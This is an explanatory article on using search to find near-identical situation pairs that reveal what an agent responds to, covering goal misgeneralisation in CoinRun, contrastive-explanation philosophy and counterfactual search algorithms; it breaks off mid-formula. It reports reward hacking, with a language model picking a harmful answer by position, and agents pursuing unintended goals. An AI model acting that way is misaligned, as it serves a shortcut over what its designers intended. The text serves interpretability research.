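# Using search to find pairs of near-identical situations that show what an agent is responding to

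## What is a counterfactual pair, and why would anyone want one?

A counterfactual pair consists of a situation, an edited copy of it, and a record of what an agent did in each. Machine learning researchers use these pairs to find out what an agent is responding to. If the agent acts differently in the copy, something in the edit caused the difference. A person can write the copy by hand, or a search algorithm can try many edits and keep those that change the agent's behaviour. Search is useful when nobody knows beforehand what to edit.

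An agent is any system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a program that plays a video game, a chess engine or a language model replying to a prompt. The state is the situation at one moment, such as a game screen, a board position or the text of the prompt. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A feature is any property of the state that could influence the choice, such as a coin's position or colour. In most current systems the policy is a neural network with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell directly from those numbers which features affect its choices.

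### An agent in a corridor

A hypothetical agent starts in the middle of a corridor one square wide, with a wall at the right end and an opening at the left. It can step left or right. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's policy so that actions leading to reward become more frequent. The agent received reward for touching a coin, and in every training run the coin lay on the last square, beside the right-hand wall. The trained agent steps right every time.

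The agent may be going to the coin, but it could equally be going to the wall, or stepping right regardless of what is there. All three rules choose the same action in every state s the agent met in training, so π_coin(s) = π_wall(s), and we can't tell them apart by watching more of the same runs. To distinguish the coin rule from the wall rule, we need a state s′ where π_coin(s′) ≠ π_wall(s′), and only some edits to the corridor produce one.

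| Edit | "Goes to the coin" | "Goes to the wall" | "Always steps right" | Separates coin from wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | right | no |
| Move the coin to the left end | left | right | right | yes |
| Move the wall to the left end, leave the coin | right | left | right | yes |
| Paint the coin blue | right | right | right | no |

If the engineers move the coin and the agent now steps left, that is evidence against the wall rule. If it still steps right, that is evidence against the coin rule, but the wall rule and "always steps right" both fit the result, and the engineers have to move the wall to choose between them. Painting the coin also gives a valid counterfactual pair, but it doesn't help them choose between any of these rules. It would help someone who wondered whether the agent recognises the coin by its colour. How useful a pair is therefore depends on which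 rival explanations someone has in mind. Philosophers similarly hold that an explanation contrasts a fact with a foil, the alternative that did not happen.

The best pairs, called minimal pairs, differ in only one respect, or as little as possible. Changing only one thing is harder than it looks, even in a bare corridor. The agent starts in the middle, so moving the coin from one end to the other keeps its distance from the agent the same, but it also empties one square and fills another. An agent that avoided empty squares beside walls would also change direction. A confound is anything that changes along with the intended feature and could itself explain the result.

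Many agents act partly at random, so a single run in each state is weak evidence. Experimenters instead compare behaviour rates, the share of repeated runs that show a given behaviour. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes an experiment that is much like the corridor, but in text. Language models were trained on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. They were then given an unrelated question with one harmful option and one honest one, 50 times in each order. The most susceptible model chose the harmful option in 84% of runs when it was in position A and in 0% when it was in position B. Versions of the model trained on shuffled answers stayed near 0% in both orders, so a preference for the harmful text cannot explain the result. The result comes from only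 one prompt, and some larger models in the same study resisted the shortcut in maths.

Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an outcome its designers did not intend. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training carries this risk in any environment that is ambiguous between two goals, even if every reward is correct. Partial ambiguity can also be enough. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a policy with the wrong goal can still be close to optimal in average reward, the usual measure, if the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training.

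### The CoinRun experiment

The corridor is a simplified version of a real case. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before. The result has become the standard illustration of the problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it.

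The team designed this test without a search. They already suspected that an agent might learn a position instead of an object, so they built levels in which the object was not at its usual position. They also saw that "runs to the end" was ambiguous, since the agent might be heading for the tall wall there, so they made that wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, which favours "moves right" over "goes to the wall".

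Counting coins alone would have given a less clear answer. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun*, their agent picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right picked it up in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. It was clearer that the agent wasn't seeking the coin in a level where it jumped repeatedly at the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind the agent.

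Fairly little variety in training can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough for the agent to follow the coin anywhere. But in a maze version of the experiment, with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location. Adding variety also works only if the engineer knows which two features to separate.

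### Why search for pairs?

The list of possible causes is usually much longer. A game screen has thousands of pixels and a prompt may have hundreds of words, any of which could matter, alone or in combination. Experimenters testing language models have usually avoided this difficulty by planting the cause themselves. They insert a hint into a question, remove it, and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead studied behaviour from ordinary use, whose causes are varied and not known in advance. An automated investigator flagged odd responses and tried edits to the prompt.

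In one of its cases, Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, had to explain a short script containing a function that draws random numbers and takes two inputs named "max" and "min". The model stated the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. In hindsight the cause is plausible, since the old names suggest a range that the code does not compute. But a tester would have had to think of changing the names first, and a 50-line script has a great many other details to consider.

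Search is appealing because it doesn't require a theory of why the agent acts as it does. To try an edit, an algorithm needs only a way to alter the state and a way to run the policy on the result. A successful search finds an edit that flips the agent's action, but someone still has to work out what the edit changed that mattered.

### From a changed action to a goal

People tend to mix up three claims when they describe a pair. The weakest is that an edit changes the action. A stronger one is that a named feature, such as the coin's position, drives the action. The strongest is that the agent pursues a goal. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

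Running the agent in both states shows whether an edit changes its action. One run per state is enough for an agent that always acts the same way in a given state, but an agent that varies needs repeated runs. Karvonen and colleagues count it as true that an edit changes a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moves by 15 or less. They treat only these measured results as ground truth, not the written explanations that accompany the pairs, because many of the explanations are probably wrong in part or leave out an important cause.

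Researchers can name the wrong feature when they explain an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it appeared to follow colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze to test this explanation. The first agent made the same choice. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem.

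This happens because the agents receive an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. Which grid it came to rely on depended on the random seed of the training run. "Colour" was too broad a name for this, and few people would have listed "brightness in the red channel" as a feature. The more specific account is still incomplete, because an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained only about half of the variation in how agents chose between the gem and the red line (an R² of 0.56).

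Even if we have identified the right feature, saying that the agent has a goal is a much larger claim, because it implies predictions about many other pairs. An agent whose goal is the coin should go around an obstacle to reach it, or turn back after running past it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent in a similar way, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. On that view, an agent in the corridor should adjust and still reach the coin if its left and right controls were swapped.

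A feature can influence what an agent does without being the agent's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to cross a grid to a target square. They compared grids that were identical except that one had a key, which opened nothing, on one of two equally short paths. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the target slightly less often than without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). The key affected the model's route, but it would be odd to conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys.

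A deeper worry is that "the goal" may never be one definite thing. A mouse in a maze could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues from questions like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Further edits help, such as swapping the cheese for another piece and seeing what the mouse does, but there will always be some finer distinction left to test. Arghal and colleagues point out that experiments on behaviour can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and that the experimenter can design its environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming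 that a model of the world guides its behaviour.

Still, describing agents as having goals can help predict their behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then tested each on 276 pairings of objects. For each agent, they fitted a single score to every object. In about 90% of held-out pairings, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents retrained on a new object still favoured features of the old one, so they were pursuing a mixture of old and new features that their current task would not have revealed.

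### Pairs as input to activation patching

Counterfactual pairs have a further use inside the network. Activation patching means copying internal values, called activations, from a network's run on one state into its run on another, to see which of them matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs a language model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about which landmark the prompt names; repeating this across the network gives a map. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did the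 same with a cheese-seeking agent from the Langosco team, and picked out eleven groups of activations that seemed to track the cheese. Copying these in from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's likeliest action in 40% of cases, against 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The choice of pair limits what patching can find. Two prompts about landmarks will not expose the parts of the network that register that the answer should be a city, because those parts do the same thing in both runs. Nor does patching one place at a time generally show whether its effect would persist if another part of the network changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

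## What does the difference between two cases explain?

The causes of an agent's choice include every pixel it reads and every learned number in its network, so a complete list would be true but nearly useless. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, which leaves open what information to give. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke, such as fuel reaching the engine, also make the car run, so removing one might only stop the engine. A mechanic needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

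### Facts and foils

Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel argued around 1980 that why-questions generally have this form. Garfinkel's example was the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. In *Contrastive explanation* (2021), Miller recounts Garfinkel's view that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

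Van Fraassen gave the general form of a why-question as "why P, in contrast to the rest of X?", where P is the fact and X, the contrast class, contains P and the alternatives to it, called foils. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean "rather than throw it away" or "rather than some other fruit". Gijsbers (2011) notes in *Explanation and determination* that "because he was hungry" may be a good answer if the foil is throwing the apple away, but it doesn't explain why Adam chose an apple over a pear.

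### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton proposed that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should name a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. For example, if Smith developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains the difference as long as Jones never had syphilis. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed paresis and Jones did not.

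The rule closely follows John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it does not. If the cases differ in only one possible cause, and it is present only where the effect occurs, we can infer that it is a cause. Mill's method is used to discover the causes of an effect, whereas Lipton's rule is used to select which of them to cite in explaining it. Experimenters who use counterfactual pairs do both when they discover from a pair what made the agent act differently and then cite that difference as the explanation.

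Lewis had offered another rule for explaining why P happened rather than Q, which was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. He went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain the choice, because he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that the rule accepts too many causes. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash.

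Lipton also considers repairing the rule by applying it to kinds of cause, such as "an invitation", instead of particular causes. That correctly excludes the Monash invitation when both universities invited Lewis. But if Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the repaired rule wrongly excludes the Monash invitation even when only Monash invited him. Lipton's own rule gets both cases right because it depends on whether Oxford actually invited him.

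Lipton admits that he has no principled account of what makes an event "corresponding". For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that explains nothing. Counterfactual pairs mostly avoid this problem because the altered state is a copy of the original, so we can usually match their features one by one.

Pairs of near-identical situations also come close to an experiment that Lipton thought we could only wish for. He argues that when we compare Smith, who has a disease, with Jones, who doesn't, Jones often stands in for Smith as he would have been without the disease. We can't observe that version of Smith, but with a software agent we can reload the same state, change something and run the same policy again.

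When we compare two cases, we ask what would have had to be different earlier to produce a different outcome, and there are usually many answers. If the winner of a race had lost, he might have run slower, or someone else might have run faster. Lipton argues that a specific foil reduces this vagueness. "Lost to Christie" is narrower than "lost", and when the foil is a real second case, we hold fixed whatever the two cases share. A search algorithm has a similar problem, because many different edits could make an agent step left. The usual solution is to prefer the smallest edit, but Lipton's account gives no way to measure size. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, note that the measures in use often have little theoretical or empirical support.

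### The corridor agent with two foils

Suppose the corridor agent can also stay where it is, and the corridor has a ceiling lamp. The agent stays while the lamp is dark and steps towards the coin while the lamp is lit.

| Lamp | Coin | Action |
|---|---|---|
| lit | right end | step right |
| lit | left end | step left |
| dark | right end | stay |
| dark | left end | stay |

The lamp is lit, the coin is at the right end, and the agent steps right. It steps right rather than left because the coin is on the right. The lamp doesn't explain this choice, since the agent needs a lit lamp to step in either direction, just as Lewis had friends in both places. But the lamp does explain why the agent steps right rather than staying. The coin's position doesn't explain that, since moving the coin would never make the agent stay.

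The agent and its action are the same in both questions, and both answers are correct. A search for any edit that changes the action might therefore return the dark lamp, which would not show an engineer how the agent chooses its direction. To find that out, the engineer has to specify the foil "left" before the search.

An explanation of why an agent went right rather than left may not explain why it went right. Lipton's example, as Gijsbers reports it, is that his taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but may not explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Lipton was replying to a view like the philosopher Dennis Temple's, on which "why right rather than left?" is just two ordinary questions, "why right?" and "why not left?". Gijsbers adds that the contrast allows us to take for granted that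 one of the two things happened. In the corridor, this means we can take for granted that the agent moves.

Gijsbers also argues that the answer needs its own contrast, so a full explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". For example, "The coin is on the right" explains the agent's direction if it means "on the right rather than on the left".

### Miller's formal definition

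Tim Miller, a computer scientist, turned Lipton's rule into a definition that applies to software. The definition uses structural causal models, which are sets of variables and equations that determine their values. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and recompute everything that depends on it.

Miller builds on a definition of causes by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In their account, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

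- X = x is true and the event happened.
- The event would not have happened if X had taken some other values. In checking this, we may hold other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

Miller defines the cause of a contrast between a fact and a foil as a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which assigns two sets of values to the same variables. The values x must be a partial cause of the fact, meaning any part of an actual cause. The foil must be false, and the values y must be a partial cause of it in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two sides must differ in every variable, which is Lipton's condition, and the pair must include as many variables as these rules permit.

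In Miller's example, a program labels a picture of an arthropod "bee" if the animal has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger, and "fly" if it has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. The contrastive causes of "bee rather than fly" are ⟨four wings, two wings⟩ and ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩. Having six legs is a cause of the label "bee", but not a contrastive cause, because flies have six legs too. For the agent under the lamp, the contrastive cause is ⟨coin right, coin left⟩ when the foil is "left" and ⟨lamp lit, lamp dark⟩ when the foil is "stay".

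### One case or two?

Miller distinguishes counterfactual questions ("why P rather than Q?"), which compare what happened with an alternative that did not, from bi-factual questions ("why P here, but Q there?"), which compare two situations that both happened. He mentions a study in which clinicians using an AI system for diagnosis wanted to see previous patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. At the time, he knew of no work in explainable AI that dealt with bi-factual questions.

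A searched pair raises a bi-factual question, because the agent actually runs in both states. But people usually search for a pair to answer a counterfactual question about the original state, and they use the second run as the alternative they had in mind. This is valid if the edit works like an intervention and introduces no confound. Otherwise, the pair still raises a bi-factual question but may not answer the counterfactual one.

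Miller's bi-factual question also covers pairs in which the outcome stays the same although someone expected it to change. In CoinRun, for example, people were surprised that the agent kept running to the right after the coin had moved. A search that keeps only pairs with different outcomes would discard such cases.

Gijsbers thinks that philosophers, Lipton included, have confused two kinds of contrast. Adam could not both eat the apple and throw it away, so explaining why he ate it already explains why he did not throw it away. Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill. Explaining their case takes two explanations that use the same generalisation, that people with untreated syphilis, and only they, get paresis. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. (He sets aside the fact that most people with syphilis never develop paresis.)

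Explaining the difference between the two runs of a counterfactual pair assumes that one rule governs the agent in both states. That assumption could be false. For example, an agent might follow a coin in familiar corridors but step left whenever a corridor looks unfamiliar. If moving the coin to the left end makes the corridor look unfamiliar, the agent will step left, and we might wrongly conclude that it followed the coin. Trying the same edit in several corridors would help check the assumption.

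The difference between two cases may also be only part of what an experiment reveals. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* (Aizawa, 2025) describes an experiment with rats that already knew a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. Hungry rats went to the food and thirsty rats to the water. The psychologist Edward Tolman explained the difference by what each rat needed, but he also inferred that both groups had a mental map of the maze. Similarly, in the corridor example, the coin's position explains why the agent steps right in one state and left in the other, but "it steps towards the coin" describes what the agent does in both. Someone who looks only for differences could miss this shared rule.

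### When either cause is enough

Lipton's rule and Mill's method work best when removing a cause removes its effect. An agent might step right if the coin or the wall is on the right, and otherwise stay. When both are on the right, the step is overdetermined, because the agent still steps right if only one of them is removed. A tester who tried one edit at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores both.

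| What is on the right | "Coin or wall" | "Coin and wall" | "Coin only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | right | right | right |
| Wall | right | stay | stay |
| Coin | right | stay | right |
| Neither | stay | stay | stay |

Removing both the coin and the wall flips the action, but it would do so under all three rules in the table. To identify the "or" rule, the tester also needs the two middle rows, where the action does not change. It can also help to start from a different state, such as one with a coin and no wall, where removing the coin is enough to make this agent stay.

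Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the coin and the wall together are one actual cause, and each is part of it. That is enough for Miller's definition to count "coin rather than no coin" as a contrastive cause, even though changing only the coin would not change the action. So a feature can help explain a contrast even when no single-feature edit at that state would reveal it.

Pre-emption is harder. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws harder, so her rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it. Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw, but Suzy still broke it. An agent could work the same way if it looks for a coin first and checks for a wall only if it finds none. In a state with both, the coin causes the agent's move, but the wall would have caused the same move if the coin were absent.

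This agent chooses the same action as the "coin or wall" agent in all four rows of the table, so no pair built from those states can distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl's definition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's by holding fixed an intermediate fact, that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break. The equivalent test for the agent is to remove the coin while keeping its wall check switched off, which requires intervening inside the network, as activation patching does.

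McAreavey and Liu found a problem with Miller's account in cases like these. Miller defined what counts as an explanation for a particular person using an early definition by Halpern and Pearl, which takes into account what the person already knows. Halpern later replaced that definition. Suppose either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the person doesn't know what happened. Under the early definition, nothing counts as an explanation of the fire. Halpern's later definition allows the lightning and the match, along with the trivial answer that the fire explains itself.

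Adding a contrast can make the problem worse. In another version of the fire, lightning alone can start it, but a match can start it only if benzine has been spilled. The person knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine too. Miller's definition then gives four explanations of why there was a fire rather than no fire. None includes the lightning, and one is that there was no match rather than a match.

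McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements, one based on Halpern's later definition and one on a further revision by the philosopher Jan Borner. Both bring back the lightning and drop the missing match. McAreavey and Liu also show that in all three versions, one side of the pair partly explains the fact, the other partly explains the foil in an altered model, and the two sides differ in every variable. The result is therefore only as good as the underlying definition of explanation. Their proof also requires that the fact and the foil are never both true, an assumption Miller's proof left unstated.

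### Which properties can hold together

Even with a sound definition, no method of explanation can have every property we might want. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) listed nine desirable properties for methods that explain a classifier's decisions. They proved that seven combinations of these properties are impossible and that, after accounting for logical implications among the properties, each other combination is satisfied by some method. An agent that always acts the same way in a given state is a classifier in their sense, with actions as the classes.

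Their analysis yields five types of counterfactual explanation. Necessary reasons are values in the current state whose absence would change the decision, while sufficient reasons are values whose presence would change it.

| Type | What it tells us | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Without these values, the agent never takes this action | no |
| Sceptical necessary | Changing exactly these values in this state, to anything else, changes the action | no |
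| Global sufficient | With these values, the agent never takes this action | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values that this state lacks | no |
| Credulous sufficient | Putting these new values into this state changes the action | yes |

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those that look for the nearest input with a different outcome, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These guarantee a different outcome in the current state, but not in others. For example, the "coin or wall" agent steps right in a corridor with a coin on the right and no wall. "No coin" is a credulous sufficient reason, because removing the coin makes the agent stay. It isn't a sceptical one, because the agent would still step right without a coin if there were a wall.

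One of the impossibility results is that no method can always return an answer, use only values that the present state lacks, and give the stronger guarantee that those values exclude the original action everywhere. Suppose an agent steps right when two lamps are both lit or both dark, and left when they differ. If both lamps are now lit, darkening either one makes the agent step left. But the agent also steps right when both are dark, so a dark lamp does not rule out stepping right. No other set of new values does either.

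Suppose we want a single explanation for every state in which this agent steps right, and we want it to contain only values that those states lack. The agent steps right when both lamps are lit and when both are dark. Together, these two states contain every possible value, so the explanation would be empty. In general, no method can always give a non-empty explanation made of values the state lacks and also give the same explanation for every state with the same action. An edit to one state may therefore be a poor summary of the policy.

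Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because they are shorter and cover many changes. For example, "It stepped right because the lamp was lit" covers every other setting the lamp might have. But their framework assumes a known list of features, each with a limited number of values. Someone testing an agent that plays a video game could list the pixels, but would still have to decide which groups of pixels make up a coin or a wall.

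## How does a search find a small change that alters the agent's choice?

A search for a counterfactual pair starts from one state and looks for the nearest possible state in which the agent acts differently. In symbols, we want the state s′ that

minimises d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s) and s′ ∈ S.

Here d measures the distance between states, π(s) is the action the policy chooses in s, and S is the set of states that count as possible. For a particular foil a′, the first condition becomes π(s′) = a′. Before running the search, an engineer has to decide which edits to permit, which states count as possible, how to measure distance and what counts as a different action. Each decision can change which pair the search returns.

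### Setting up the search

Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, look for the fewest edits to a planning problem that would allow a plan with some desired property. In their example, a driver has to deliver meat and coffee by truck, but the truck is at the depot, the driver is at the coffee shop, and nobody can walk between them. The search can give quite different explanations of this failure, depending on which edits the engineer permits. It can move the driver to the depot if edits to the starting state are permitted, or it might let the driver operate the truck from the coffee shop if the engineer permits only edits to the conditions for each action.

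The example also shows why the search needs a set of possible states. Each edit to the starting state changes one true-or-false fact, so a single edit can solve the problem by adding "the driver is at the depot" without removing "the driver is at the coffee shop", which puts the driver in two places at once. Gigante and colleagues let the user add plausibility constraints to rule out such states, so that moving the driver takes two edits.

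Images are harder to constrain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that changes people can barely see may give an image a completely different label, apparently because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real ones. They warn that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original.

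They also show that the changes a search finds depend heavily on how it measures distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. When they measured distance by adding up squared changes, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. When they divided the size of each change by how much that feature typically varies, the search left the grade average alone and cut the exam score to 34. Exam scores span a much wider range than grade averages, so the first measure treated a typical change in exam score as much larger than a typical change in grade average.

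A feature that the search doesn't change may still affect the agent's choice. When Wachter and colleagues used the second distance, the search changed race for the black students in their sample but not for the white students. They explain that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the prediction depends on race, but one that doesn't change it is no evidence that race is irrelevant.

The last decision is what counts as a different action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) studied an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. Each action specifies where to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move, up to ten. The search accepted any change of action, so sending nine bikes rather than ten would have counted as a flip. Naming a foil, the specific alternative action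 the agent must switch to, avoids such trivial flips, but the search may have to move further from the original situation.

### Trying every edit

The simplest method is to try all single edits, then all pairs of edits, and so on. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 300 permitted edits, each either made or not, the counts are as follows.

| Edits made together | Combinations | Time at one second per test |
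|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 44,850 | 12.5 hours |
| 3 | 4,455,100 | 52 days |
| 4 | 330,791,175 | 10 years |

A small game-playing network might need only a millisecond per test, which would reduce the 52 days to about 75 minutes. But if the agent's behaviour varies between runs and each state needs 30 runs, every search time in the table is 30 times longer. If 1% of edits with no real effect also seem to change the agent's behaviour by chance, a search through all the pairs will produce about 450 false flips. Engineers can remove most of these by testing each apparent flip again in new runs.

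The shortcut of combining only the single edits that look promising fails for the "coin or wall" agent, because removing just the coin or just the wall gives no sign that removing both would work. There might be a sign if a single edit slightly shifts the policy's probabilities without changing its action.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches exhaustively in small games. Its algorithm tests every state one edit away from the original, then every state two edits away, and so on, continuing only from states where the agent still takes its original action. This finds all the nearest flips (states where the agent's action changes), because the agent takes its original action in every closer state. A faster version stops after testing every state at the distance of the first flip.

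One test used Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. The game has 500 states, one for each combination of 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (including inside the taxi) and four destinations. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's landmark and the trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. If the taxi was one row away, or the passenger was at another landmark, the agent drove instead.

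The full search also maps the connected region of states around the original where the agent's action stays the same. For this pickup, the region had only three states, which differed only in the destination. There are four destinations, so the fourth must have changed the action. It was presumably the landmark where the passenger was already waiting. No trip would be needed in that case, so the agent would have had no reason to learn what to do. By contrast, when the trained agent was driving south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states.

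Even here, distance depends on how the engineer describes the state. Moving the passenger to any other landmark counts as one edit, but moving the taxi from one corner to the opposite corner counts as eight. If the engineer had recorded the passenger's row and column instead, the search would have tried different neighbours.

No known shortcut to exhaustive search is guaranteed to be fast in every case. Gigante and colleagues proved that most versions of their problem are PSPACE-complete, as is finding a plan. Problems in this class need only moderate memory, but the known methods can take exponentially long. For the version where only the starting state can change, their proof uses a procedure that tries every alternative within the permitted number of edits, reusing the same memory each time.

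### Following a slope

If the policy is a neural network and the state is a list of numbers, we can calculate how a tiny change to each number would affect the output. Training uses such calculations to adjust the network. Wachter and colleagues instead keep the network fixed and adjust its input to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the network's output and y′ is the output they want. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance. They raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. This method, called gradient descent, can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they repeat it from several random starting points.

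Gradient descent on pixels easily finds the barely visible changes that fool image classifiers. One remedy is to train another network to compress each state into a short list of numbers and rebuild the state from it. The search adjusts the list, and the rebuilt state should then look realistic. Olson and colleagues generated altered Atari screens this way. However, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) note in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the compressed space may have regions that correspond to no realistic state. A small step in the compressed space may also change several features at once.

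### Similar states can be many moves apart

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which handle each input separately. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning differ in four ways:

- An agent's states are connected, because each one results from earlier states and actions.
- The reasons for an action may lie in the past or in a plan for the future.
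- An action may depend on the agent's goal, its preference between objectives or an unexpected event, as well as on visible features.
- There is no fixed training set to show which states are realistic.

An agent may walk towards a blue lock because it picked up a blue key earlier. If its policy reads only the current state, the pickup can affect its choice only through something still present, such as the key in its inventory. We can edit that without searching through the past. If the agent has a memory, we would have to edit the memory or the history too.

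Two states can look almost the same and still be hard or impossible to reach from one another through play. Moving a chess pawn back one square is a single edit, but no legal sequence of moves can do it, because pawns never move backwards. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an algorithm searching for a chess position where a certain move would be best. It found one that closely resembled the original position but that players could not reach from it under the rules. They consider such an answer useless as advice, because nobody can act on it.

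### RACCER

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, avoid unreachable states by planning forward from the current one. Their algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a state in which the agent would choose the foil. It scores each sequence on three measures, all scaled from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better:

- Reachability, R, is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity, F, is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose those actions. If it would choose three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then F = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.
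- Stochastic uncertainty, U, is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the foil after the sequence. The algorithm estimates this by playing the sequence ten times, since the environment is partly random.

The total score is L = αR + βF + γU, and the experiments weight the three measures equally.

There are far too many sequences to try them all. With six actions and a limit of 20 steps, there are about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of full length. RACCER therefore builds a tree, with the current state at the root and a branch for each action. In each of 300 rounds, it follows the branches to a state it has not yet expanded, tries every action there, scores the new states and passes the scores back towards the root. At each fork, it picks the action a with the highest value of

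Q(n, a) + C√(ln N(n) / N(n, a)),

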